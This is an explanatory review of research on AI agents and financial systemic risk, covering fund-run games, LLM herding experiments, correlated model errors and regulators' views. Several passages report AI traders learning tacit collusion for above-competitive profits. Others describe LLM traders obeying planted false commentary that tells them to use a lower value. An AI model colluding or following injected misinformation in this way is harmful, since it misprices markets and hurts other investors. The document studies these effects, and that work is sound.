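When the return was certain and everyone could see the fundamental, θ, all the agents left if θ was below about 0.558 and all stayed if it was above. An investor who expected every other active investor to decide between leaving and staying by coin toss would switch at the same point. In theory, a full run can happen at any θ up to 0.76, so the agents avoided most of the possible panics. The same sharp switch appeared in all 25 repetitions of the training.

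### The hot stove effect

In the version where the fund can default, θ is the probability that it earns its full return of 2, and otherwise the investors who stayed get nothing. The average payoff is the same as before, so an investor who cares only about averages should behave as before. The Q-learning agents instead kept leaving at values of θ up to about 0.85. At that level, staying is worth 1.7 on average if everyone stays, and still 1.11 if all the other active investors leave, so the agents were losing money by running from sound funds.

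Anand and colleagues explain this by the "hot stove effect", which the organisation theorists Denrell and March named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that once sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. An agent at θ = 0.8 might value staying at 1.6, which is correct if everyone stays. Each default multiplies this value by 0.9, so five in a row bring it down to 0.94, below the 1 that leaving always pays. The chance of such a streak is only about 1 in 3,000, but training is very long. After the streak, the agent leaves except when it explores, so it rarely learns that staying has become worthwhile again.

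An agent that overvalues staying corrects its estimate, because it keeps staying and receives the real payoffs. Only excessive caution persists. It also spreads, because each agent that leaves reduces the payoff for those that stay, which lowers their estimates too.

Further trials support this explanation. When a default still paid 0.75, with the average return unchanged, the switching point fell by about 20 percentage points and the agents no longer left in cases where staying was always better. In another version, every investor was active and the fund could run out of cash. The switching point rose to about 0.95 even though late leavers might get nothing, because a mass departure left those who stayed with nothing for certain. With a lower learning rate, the agents at θ = 0.8 learned to stay and much later drifted back to leaving, though the slowest learners were still staying when training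 ended. Anand and colleagues believe that slower learning only postpones the problem.

Much of the bias nevertheless comes from how these agents learned. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, each value depends mostly on the last ten or twenty payoffs, so a long record of success before them has little effect. By contrast, five defaults would barely change a plain average over all past payoffs. Continued exploration would also help, as Anand and colleagues acknowledge, though they consider it unrealistic because exploring costs money. But it costs very little in a simulator, where a firm would probably train such a system. An agent that withdraws from sound funds also loses its owner money, which gives the owner a strong reason to look for the fault. The result is best read as a warning about badly trained agents, since it does not show that reinforcement learning itself causes runs.

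### Language models in the same fund

The second set of investors were large language model (LLM) agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528, a 2025 model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each of the 30 investors was a separate query to the model, with the payoff formula in the prompt, and made one decision without practice. The researchers then used another language model to sort the agents' written reasoning by the assumptions it contained about the other investors.

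Default risk made almost no difference to these agents because they compared average payoffs in their written reasoning. They also did the arithmetic well. At θ = 0.7, for example, they correctly calculated the break-even point as 26.7 departures.

They were much worse at coordinating. In the middle range, some agents left and some stayed, although all had received the same prompt and the researchers had set the model's randomness to zero. At θ = 0.55, some agents assumed in their written reasoning that the others would stay for the higher payoff, and only these agents stayed. The rest assumed that everyone would play safe, or that each agent would leave with a probability of one half, or looked only at the worst case. At this level, an agent that stays earns less than one that leaves once 14 others have left.

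The LLM agents became more predictable when they had less information. In a further treatment, each investor received only a private estimate of the fundamental, with a small random error. The agents now all reasoned that the others would leave if their estimates fell below some cutoff, and they worked out where it lay. At θ = 0.55, with errors of up to 0.05, 14 stayed and 16 left, but this split came from differences in their estimates, not in their assumptions. The Q-learning agents left more often than theory predicts when the estimates were this noisy, but they no longer all left together, so the variety in their estimates partly limited the run.

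| Treatment | Theory | Q-learning agents | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known fundamental, certain return | All leave below 0.5, all stay above 0.76, either in between | All leave below 0.558, all stay above | As theory at the extremes, split in between |
| Known fundamental, possible default | The same | Leave up to about 0.85 | Almost the same as without default |
| Private estimates, small errors (up to 0.01) | Leave if the estimate is below a cutoff of about 0.57 | Close to theory | Close to theory |
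| Private estimates, larger errors (up to 0.05) | The same cutoff, with some leaving and some staying near it | More leave than theory predicts, but not all | Close to theory |

The LLM results come from a single model and depend somewhat on the prompt's wording. When Anand and colleagues removed every reference to funds and investing from the prompt, fewer agents left. They conjecture that training on human feedback made the model cautious about money.

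The main limitation for studying systemic risk is that the game models nothing outside the fund. A hurried sale has a fixed cost of 25%, however much the fund sells, and does not affect anyone else. No investor borrows, so falling prices cannot set off a loop of forced sales and further price falls. The experiment can therefore indicate how easily a run starts, but not how far it would spread.

The formula suggests that lowering λ could stop a run. A fund with more cash or easily sold assets has a lower λ, and at λ = 0 withdrawals do not harm the investors who stay. Some real funds achieve much the same effect by charging departing investors for the cost of the sales they cause. Neither measure would prevent the hot stove effect, which can affect an agent even without other investors.

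### Herding among professionals and language models

In the fund game, investors must guess what others will do. In many markets they can see what others have done, which makes herding possible. In a US Federal Reserve staff paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino (2009) had run in London with 32 finance professionals.

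In this experiment an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader receives a private signal, white for 100 and blue for 0, that is right 70% of the time. Eight traders act one after another, and everyone can see the earlier trades. They trade with a computer, which sets the price at its estimate of the asset's value given the trades so far. Before each trade, all the traders state what they would do with a white signal and with a blue one. A trader who would buy in both cases is ignoring the signal. If most earlier trades were purchases, this counts as herding.

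In the first of the two main versions, the computer sets the price as if every trade were informed. The price therefore already reflects what earlier trades reveal, and herding is never profitable. In the second, the computer sets the price as if only about 14% of trades were informed, so the price moves too little and herding can be profitable.

Hansen and Lee gave nearly the same instructions to four language models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. In the first version of the experiment, the models on average followed their own signal in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. They never herded, but they traded against the majority in 9% of decisions, about as often as the professionals. The human breakdown in the table comes from the 2026 version of the paper, which separates herding from other ways of ignoring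 a signal.

| Decision, when herding can pay | Professionals | LLM agents | LLM agents told when to herd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow own signal | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Follow one signal, do not trade on the other | 20.1% | 2.6% | 21.9% |
| Herd | 6.2% | 0% | 47.4% |
| Trade against the majority on either signal | 2.4% | 0% | 6.6% |
| Same trade on either signal, no majority to follow | 3.4% | 0% | 5.4% |
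| Do not trade on either signal | 16.5% | 0% | 0% |

The models herded less than people, as Hansen and Lee conclude, but the professionals herded in only about one decision in twenty in either version, so there was little herding to eliminate. A bigger difference is that the professionals often declined to trade. These figures are weak evidence that AI advice would have prevented any particular bubble.

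Other laboratory markets have produced broadly similar results. Hansen and Lee cite experiments by Henning and colleagues, in which LLM traders kept prices close to an asset's true value, and experiments by Muntoni, in which AI agents produced steadier prices than human traders. Muntoni's result changed with the models' settings and the wording of the prompts.

### When herding pays

The models' independence was partly a mistake, because they often ignored the evidence in earlier trades. In one session of the second version, the earlier traders had bought four times, sold once and abstained once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 reasoned that the asset was worth 70 with a white signal and 30 with a blue one, so it planned to sell on blue. These estimates used only its own signal and left out the earlier purchases, which were also strong evidence. The correct values were 96 with a white signal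 and 83 with a blue one, so a trader seeking profit would have bought in either case. The same omission appeared in about 63% of the reasoning texts.

Hansen and Lee then added a line to the prompt whenever following the crowd was optimal in theory. After a series of purchases, they told the agent that "it is optimal to follow the herd and buy regardless of the signal". Herding rose from zero to an average of 47% of decisions. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 herded in 75% of decisions, Claude 3.7 in 40% and Nova Pro in none.

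The instruction gave the agents the answer, so this does not prove that a model told to maximise profit would discover herding for itself. Hansen and Lee intend the instruction as a stand-in for the fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) that a financial firm would probably carry out. Firms have a clear incentive to do this, because the agents' average expected profit per decision rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. Unlike the hot stove effect, which costs an agent's owner money, herding here makes the owner money, so competition between firms would tend to spread it.

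In the 2026 version, Hansen and Lee examined how this could affect prices by simulating 100 trades in a row, using the rates of behaviour from the experiment. With the ordinary LLM agents, prices moved quickly to the asset's true value, even if half of the traders behaved like the human professionals. With the agents told when to herd, prices in the typical simulation reached the true value even faster. In three-quarters of these simulations, the final price was within 0.13 of the true value. In the worst, it was wrong by 99.99 out of a possible 100, because the early signals were misleading and everyone followed them. Carlson and Doyle's tuned forest also performed very well in ordinary conditions but had rare, very large losses. The simulation assumes that traders never change their habits, so it must exaggerate how long such an error would last.

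In a separate test, the researchers made red the good signal and green the bad one. Claude 3.5 did the opposite of what its signal implied in every decision, despite clear instructions. Traders who all relied on that model would have been wrong together even without herding, which is a common-mode failure. Claude 3.7 was not affected, so this fault may disappear as models improve.

Improved models could also herd more. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and Hansen and Lee were still presenting results from the same four in June 2026. A stronger model that drew the right conclusion from the earlier purchases would value the asset at 83 after a blue signal, and would buy. In theory, better reasoning should therefore produce more herding in this game, even if nobody instructs the models to herd. This prediction would be cheap to test with current models.

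### Independent signals and shared news

The design of the herding experiment also excludes what may be a greater danger than herding, which is many agents reacting in the same way to the same information. Each trader's signal was drawn separately at random, so agents that followed their own signals made different trades, even if they were copies of one model. Investors in real markets mostly read the same news. If a thousand agents interpret one announcement in the same way, they will all sell at once, even though none of them has herded by Hansen and Lee's definition.

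*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of research on how markets match buyers with sellers, explains that a market can produce sensible prices from naive traders as long as their mistakes are independent and cancel out, but the mistakes of similar models may not. Hansen and Lee cite a finding by Cheng and colleagues that ChatGPT outages affect investors' trading decisions and market outcomes, a sign that the concern is already practical. It is a separate question whether the errors of different companies' models grow more alike as the models get stronger.

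### Traders that learn to hold back

Traders can also coordinate by trading less. In an invented example, two traders know that a share priced at 100 is worth 130, and each unit either of them buys raises the price by 1. If they compete, each buys 10 units, the price reaches 120 and each makes 100. If each buys only 7.5 units, the price stops at 115 and each makes 112.5, but the price reflects less of what they know. The arrangement is fragile, because one trader could make about 127 by buying 11.25 units while the other still bought 7.5.

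In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) investigated whether reinforcement-learning traders learn to collude on their own. They worked out in theory when informed speculators could collude, then replaced the speculators with learning algorithms in a simulated market. As the discussant Yang (2025) explains, the algorithms used Q-learning in an infinitely repeated version of Albert Kyle's standard trading model, in which informed traders have to be cautious because their orders move the price against them. The algorithms settled on strategies that earned profits above the competitive level, without agreement, communication or intent.

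The traders reached this outcome in two ways. In the first, each trader holds back as long as the price is what it would be if everyone were holding back, and trades aggressively for a time if it is not. This threat works only if traders can detect cheating from the price. Dou and colleagues find this behaviour where random trading adds little noise to the price and many other investors do not respond to information.

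The other way, which they call "over-pruning bias", is a shared flaw in learning that operates where the threat does not, including in markets whose prices are already efficient. When an aggressive trade turns out badly by chance, the algorithm drops it and rarely tries it again. If all the traders discard their aggressive strategies like this, they compete less and each of them profits. Anand and colleagues see a resemblance to the behaviour of their fund investors. Similar errors made the speculators richer and the fund investors poorer, so one cannot tell from the learning method alone whether an agent's mistakes will help or hurt its owner.

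In an opinion piece, *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objected to the word "collusion", arguing that there can be no secret agreement without an agreement and no wrongdoing without intent. This objection matters a great deal to a court, since liability under competition law usually depends on an agreement, but not to other investors in the market, who face the same prices whatever the cause.

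Dou and colleagues wrote in an earlier draft that collusion between AI traders can make prices less informative and markets less liquid. Liquidity cushions prices against large orders, and it ran out in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. A market with permanently slightly lower liquidity would presumably move further when a large, poorly executed order arrived. This is an inference, because the simulations examine prices after the traders' learning has settled down, not a market under sudden stress. Lower liquidity alone would also not cause a cascade, because something would still have to pass the shock on.

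Newer studies examine more capable trading programs with a more practical task, carrying out large orders, which the fund company's program also did in 2010. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) and *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) both study programs that use deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table of values with a neural network. Two such programs selling at the same time would each gain if both sold gently, so a tendency to hold back might even soften a fall in prices here.

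## Similar AI models making the same mistakes

The main worry about algorithmic monoculture in finance is that the mistakes of similar models will not cancel out. The seriousness of this problem depends on how alike the mistakes are, which has been surprisingly hard to measure.

### The limit to diversification

Suppose N investors each estimate what a share is worth. Each estimate has an error with variance s² (the average squared error, if errors average zero). Any two errors have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

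The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. Here there are N variances of s² and N(N − 1) ordered pairs, each with a covariance of rs². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

[N s² + N(N − 1) r s²] / N² = s² (r + (1 − r)/N)

The second term in the last bracket shrinks as N grows, but the first does not. With s² = 1, the variance of the average is:

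| Number of investors | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.307 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.301 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

At r = 0.3, the average of a hundred investors' estimates is only about as accurate as the average of three independent ones, and adding more investors would barely help. The variance of the average's error cannot fall below r times s², but a better model can lower this limit by reducing s². If r doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 while s² falls by two-thirds, the average becomes more accurate.

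### Do better models trade more alike?

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested this reasoning on language models. The researchers gave seven models 64 invented market situations that varied in the gap between price and fair value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered five times per situation, and the researchers averaged the answers.

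They then split each model's trades into two parts. The "corrective" part is the amount predicted from the gap alone, using a line fitted to that model's own behaviour, and the rest is "non-corrective". If a model usually buys 10 shares at a certain gap but buys 14 when the price has been rising, the extra 4 are non-corrective.

The non-corrective parts were more alike in pairs of more capable models. Ross and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Average capability and a shared developer together explained 58% of the variation between pairs with the first measure and 47% with the second. Capability accounted for this, since sharing a developer made no detectable difference. The lower limit on variance was 0.010 for the whole panel, compared with 0.021 for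 a single model, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. At that correlation, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about two independent models.

The evidence for this trend is weaker than it appears from these figures. The seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent evidence. The models listed score from 35% to 88% on MMLU-Pro, and most are their makers' smaller, cheaper versions. A very weak model gives erratic answers that correlate poorly with other models' answers, so one or two such models could account for much of the trend.

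"Non-corrective" behaviour can also be sensible. Two good models may both trade less when volatility is high, and the method counts this as correlation. Ross and colleagues also did not report whether the lower limit itself rises with capability. They acknowledge that better reasoning may shrink the variance while raising the correlation, and the claim in the paper's title depends on which effect is larger.

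### Accurate and false information

Ross and colleagues also put models into a simulated market for one asset. The asset's true value starts at 100, jumps to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and drops to 90 after two-thirds. Each AI trader receives the price, its recent history, the trader's own cash and holdings, and a slightly noisy estimate of the true value. It chooses whether to buy, sell or hold, and how much. Other traders buy and sell at random. After each round, the price moves in proportion to net purchases per trader. Each simulated market contains only one type of AI model.

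When traders had accurate information, replacing random traders with AI traders brought the price steadily closer to the true value for all three models tested. The differences between models came from how boldly they traded. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three, traded most cautiously and left the largest pricing error.

In the second experiment, every AI trader also received eight pieces of commentary each round. In one version, the commentary was ordinary and mixed. In the other, every piece was a claim that the displayed value was 25–30% too high, with an instruction to use the lower figure.

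| Model | Order size per unit of mispricing | Remaining price error, accurate information | Orders in the right direction, mixed commentary | Orders in the right direction, false commentary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Flash Lite in the first experiment) | 1.51 | 1.33 | 100% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 | 100% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 | 100% | 42% |

When the commentary was false, the price error rose with the share of AI traders. When all the traders were AI, the error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. A trader that takes 25–30% off a true value of 120 estimates it at 84–90, so it sells at a price of 100 when it should buy.

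This is a clear example of a common-mode failure through a shared input. It is not evidence that similar models are more dangerous than different ones, because any trader who followed the commentary would have made the same mistake. To isolate the effect of similarity, the researchers would have needed markets with a mixture of models, or false commentary that reached only some traders. Their own analysis implies that a mixture would not have reduced the correlation much, because using several vendors removes only the part that comes from the models' design and leaves the part that comes from their shared surroundings. In their simulation, even starting with identical portfolios made agents behave alike, because they ran out of cash or shares at about the same time.

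### When agreement does no harm

In the market with accurate information, the AI traders agreed with one another and the price improved. A high rate of agreement is therefore not dangerous in itself, but agreement on a wrong value is harmful, and the harm grows as more traders share that value.

Agreement on the right answer can also cause trouble if the system cannot absorb everyone acting on it at once. In the fund-run game that Anand and colleagues studied, leaving is the correct choice for each investor once enough others leave, but the withdrawals still damage the fund. By contrast, a wrong price does not start a cascade in the market that Ross and colleagues simulated, because nobody borrows, so nobody has to sell when the price falls, and the price has no effect on the asset's true value.

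### Better algorithms and worse decisions

Each firm may have good reason to adopt the same model. In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that a more accurate shared algorithm can lead to worse decisions overall. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) explains the result, in which two firms, choosing in random order, each hire one person from the same applicants. Each firm can use its own algorithm, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or a more accurate one available to both. Under some plausible assumptions, there is always a level of accuracy at which each firm prefers the shared algorithm whatever the other does, but the people hired are worse on average than if both firms had used their own.

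In this example, which uses invented numbers, one excellent applicant is worth 10 to a firm and two ordinary applicants are worth 5 each. An algorithm either recognises the excellent applicant or ranks that person last. Each firm's own algorithm makes this mistake 40% of the time, while the shared algorithm makes it 20% of the time.

If both firms use their own algorithms, they miss the excellent applicant only when both algorithms fail, which happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If both use the shared algorithm, they miss the applicant 20% of the time, because the second firm repeats the first one's mistake. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

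| | Other firm uses its own | Other firm uses the shared one |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Firm uses the shared one | 7.8 | 7.0 |

Each firm does better by switching to the shared algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore switch, and each ends up with 7.0 instead of 7.1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it gives a reason to expect monoculture even among firms that understand the problem. The firms' combined result is best when they use different algorithms, because both then fail only 8% of the time.

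The loss in this example is small, and Hedden and Raghavan stress that the original result also shows only a modest gap, under particular conditions. They cite later work by Kleinberg and others, which found that the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach when they can choose freely between algorithms. Firms that benefit from an independent source of information will tend to look for one.

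### Shared wrong answers

The hiring model assumes that the firms' own algorithms err independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined whether language models do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They counted how often two models that were both wrong had chosen the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice tests from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's HELM.

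| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. On Hugging Face, where the models' designs are public, a shared base architecture added about 8 points. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even after allowing for these factors. Some pairs' shared errors were hard to explain. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

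Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of CVs and job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms each using a randomly chosen model, around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. The random figure is too low to be a fair baseline, because some applicants are poor matches for the job and good algorithms should agree on that.

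### Choosing what to compare with

Random choice is also a questionable standard for the test questions, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Garg, who worked on the leaderboard study, has since co-written a broader criticism of such measurements, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026). The three researchers argue that nobody can tell whether models agree too much without first deciding how much agreement to expect.

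Suppose that half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. Two models each answer 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones correctly, so each scores 50% overall, and their errors on each question are independent. Both are right or both are wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the questions, whereas someone who knew only their overall scores would expect 50%. The difference arises purely because the same questions are easy or hard for both models.

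Jo and colleagues re-analysed the two leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each question is. Much of the apparent similarity disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

Their second experiment shows that similarity is hard to measure when the estimates of question difficulty come from the models themselves. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed to have nothing in common, because any question they all failed simply looked hard. The similarity reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. A set of models can therefore be so uniform that researchers cannot detect the similarity by analysing that set alone. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible standard of comparison can explain away any pattern of agreement.

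They conclude that the HELM data cannot settle the question. They do find some monoculture on Hugging Face, because models there group by developer rather than by the subjects they are good at.

A hundred trading agents that fail on the same problem pose much the same systemic risk whether they fail because the models are similar or because the problem is hard. The cause does affect the remedy, because a second vendor's model will not help with a problem that is hard for every model. It also matters for deciding whether AI amplifies the risk, since people may find the same problems hard. Testing this would require comparing the models with the human traders or older programs they replace, which neither leaderboard analysis does.

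### Different vendors, different errors?

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, estimate probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters.

The correlation of 0.77 is weaker evidence of a shared fault than it seems. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters answering the same questions will have correlated errors even if their forecasts are unrelated. For example, if half the questions resolve as yes, the outcome has a variance of 0.25. Two forecasters who chose probabilities at random, with a variance of 0.04, would then have errors with a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. The comparison with people is therefore meaningful only if the human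 figures were calculated the same way. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault.

Tieman and Markou (2026) provide more careful evidence with newer models in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They tested 38 models five times on each of ten benchmarks and scored how often each pair gave the same wrong answer. A score of 0 means that a pair did so as often as chance would predict, given how often the two models err and how often the other models choose each wrong answer. This correction may not fully remove the effect of questions that are hard for all models.

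Tieman and Markou wanted to predict shared failures without access to the models' internals. They collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them, singly and in pairs, with ordinary file-compression software. Two texts with common patterns compress better together than two unrelated ones, so, after correcting for the mix of characters, they could measure how differently two models write. The average score for shared failure was 0.167 in the group of pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 in the group that differed most. The score hardly changed with how much the answers differed in meaning.

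Choosing a very different model had a large benefit, but even the most different pairs shared more failures than chance would predict. Vendor names are a poor guide to how much two models differ. Having different vendors had no detectable effect in Ross and colleagues' panel and a small effect in the leaderboard data. A firm that wants a real second opinion would do better to test two models for shared mistakes on its own kind of task than to buy from two companies and assume their models differ.

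### The defence of monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan think critics have overstated the case against a single shared algorithm. They reject the most common objection, that such an algorithm shuts the same people out everywhere. If there are 100 applicants and 90 jobs, ten people will be out of work whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. A single algorithm may exclude different people, but not more of them, and its bias may be easier to find and correct.

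They are also not convinced by objections about people's control over their own prospects. With a single algorithm, people have one target to manipulate, but with many, an applicant can manipulate one firm's algorithm and ignore the rest. Applicants who can afford to apply everywhere also have an advantage when there are many algorithms.

Hedden and Raghavan take objections about information more seriously. Several independent algorithms draw on more evidence than a single algorithm of the same quality, and they also explore more. If everyone relies on the same records and always picks the option with the best record, a good option with an unlucky start may never get another chance. This is the hot stove effect on the scale of a society. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a group with shared records is more likely than several groups with separate records to misjudge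 which of two options is better. In practice, a little random variation in what people choose can supply the missing exploration.

Their main reply is that a shared algorithm can combine the separate ones. In their simulations of firms hiring from 1,000 applicants, results were best when every firm used the average of all the firms' estimates, slightly worse when each firm used its own, and worst when all firms used a single ordinary estimate. They admit that pooling everyone's information may be impractical.

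This reply is convincing about accuracy but less so about systemic risk. An average cannot remove an error that all its components share, so at r = 0.3 its variance cannot fall below 0.3. Relying on the same average also makes everyone act at once. Suppose 100 funds each sell when their estimate of a share's value falls below some level. A few may sell by mistake if they make separate estimates, but if they use a common one, either all of them sell or none do. The market may be able to absorb ten sellers but not a hundred.

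The argument about exclusion does not apply to markets either. It depends on an applicant being able to take only one job, which forces firms that agree on the ranking to hire different people. Nothing similar stops a thousand funds from selling the same share. Hedden and Raghavan do not claim that their argument extends to markets, and they leave fields with a different structure to later research. Competition should help in markets too, since a trader who spots a common mistake can profit by betting against it. But this takes time and money, and traders may lack both during a crash.

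### Models of correlated AI traders

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a market in which AI traders receive signals about an asset's value that share a common error, while the errors in human traders' signals are independent. The common error makes prices more volatile. As the variance formula would suggest, adding traders does not remove this error.

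The model's most useful result is negative. Correlated signals alone do not multiply extreme losses. For that, a wrong price must change the thing it is supposed to measure, for example when a lower share price makes it more expensive for a company to borrow. The price then falls further, and AI systems retrained on the new data become more pessimistic. Losses grow by a factor of 1/(1 − k), where k is

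share of AI investors × correlation of their signals × strength of feedback ÷ price impact of trades

The same formula applies to a chain of failures in which each failure causes k more. Without feedback, k is 0 and the factor is 1.

Meng and Chen put k between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18–54% larger. These figures come from a calibration, and they have not observed such losses. They infer the share of AI investors, about 70%, from US regulatory filings that show holdings becoming more similar, a trend that could have other causes. They call their estimate of the feedback indirect.

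Meng and Chen's further claim that the danger accelerates as AI spreads depends on a doubtful step. In their model, price impact falls as more investors use AI, which raises k. They describe this as a loss of market depth, but a market is normally deeper when trades move the price less, and they define price impact as the inverse of depth.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents that act for financial firms. It is a preliminary monograph by two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity. If the agents share an underlying model, a fault in that model sets a minimum level of extreme loss, which adding more agents does not reduce. Separating the agents can limit contagion between them but does not change this minimum. A shared model also attracts attackers, because the reward for finding a weakness grows with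 the number of agents, while the effort required may not.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention can remove this risk, not monitoring, and that prevention includes limiting shared dependence on any single model. For irreversible actions, this conclusion follows largely from an assumption that no review can stop them in time. Many financial actions can be reversed for at least a short time. For example, exchanges cancelled many of the most extreme trades from May 2010 afterwards. The monograph's numbers are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee describe fitting the theory to real data as the main unsolved problem.

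## What financial authorities have found and proposed

Similar models can move a market together only if firms let them make the trades. So far, firms seem to leave few trading decisions to AI, though central banks expect that to change. Financial authorities have published much analysis, but they have raised many of their proposals only as questions in speeches.

### How much AI decides today

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a central bankers' conference in June that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly (*Agents of change*, 2026). She relied on a review by an industry standards body, so her evidence is partly the industry's description of itself. Evident, a company that tracks banks' use of AI, likewise reports in *Bank Full Monty* that agents do not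 yet trade or move customers' money on their own at scale.

The surveys are older and cover AI of every kind. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) collected the European ones for the advisory scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole. Their report, *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, has the same title as Meng and Chen's paper. In spring 2023, most EU banks neither used AI nor planned to do so soon, and very few used language models. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that these figures were probably out of date by the time they wrote. By 2024, banks were applying AI most often to customer support, money-laundering checks, fraud detection and sorting clients into groups. Asset managers used it mainly to support decisions that people made, and the few funds that advertised their use of AI performed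 no better or worse than others.

None of this evidence measures the share of trades that AI decides. Still, it makes Meng and Chen's estimate that AI investors make up about 70% of the market look high, unless "AI investors" includes the statistical programs that funds have run for decades.

Bank treasuries, which manage banks' cash, may be further ahead. Danielsson (2026) ranks them among the largest users of AI in banking in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides from the London School of Economics. He concludes that when a shock hits, an AI decides whether to protect the bank. The slides give no figures, and a treasury can use AI heavily for forecasts but leave the final decision to a person.

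### Three risks under one name

In the survey for the US Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026, 87% of contacts named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that they were worried about cyberattacks, complex AI-related financing, and the possibility that disappointing AI earnings would pull down share prices generally. The 87% is therefore a poor measure of how many of them fear the decisions AI might make.

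Warnings of this kind often combine three separate risks. AI systems may make decisions that destabilise a market. An AI supplier that many firms rely on may fail. Shares in AI companies may also fall in price, hurting the companies' lenders and investors who bought the shares with borrowed money. A collapse in AI shares would be dangerous for the same reasons as a collapse in railway or telecoms shares, whether or not AI systems were used in trading. That risk is serious for regulators, but it is not evidence about whether optimising systems make a network fragile.

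Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, spoke in Milan on 16 November 2026 about the financing of AI and the decisions AI systems make. Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’* reports that he expected the seven largest AI firms to have more than $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets by the end of the year. He was less concerned about direct losses on this debt than about investors who had borrowed to buy shares. According to CNA, he warned that AI in trading could lead to herding and that self-learning algorithms could manipulate or destabilise markets. He also thought that customers' AI agents could speed up bank runs. These were possibilities that regulators had not observed. A year earlier, his colleague Cook (2025) had said in *A Policymaker’s View Of Financial Stability* that generative AI in trading could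 increase stability as well as reduce it.

### AI and the known sources of financial crises

Cecchetti and colleagues assume that economists already know the sources of financial crises, and ask which properties of AI could make each one worse. The table gives one example for each of the five sources they discuss.

| Source of systemic risk | What it means | How AI could make it worse |
|---|---|---|
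| Liquidity mismatch | A bank or fund owes money at short notice but holds assets that are hard to sell | Investors discover a flaw in a model and rush to abandon positions based on its output |
| Common exposure | Many institutions face the same risk | Firms with similar models take similar positions |
| Interconnectedness | Trouble at one institution affects others | A few AI suppliers become hubs of the system |
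| Lack of substitutes | Very few suppliers provide a critical service | Changing to another AI supplier is expensive |
| Leverage | Borrowing magnifies booms and busts | Faster, more uniform reactions make indebted investors sell together |

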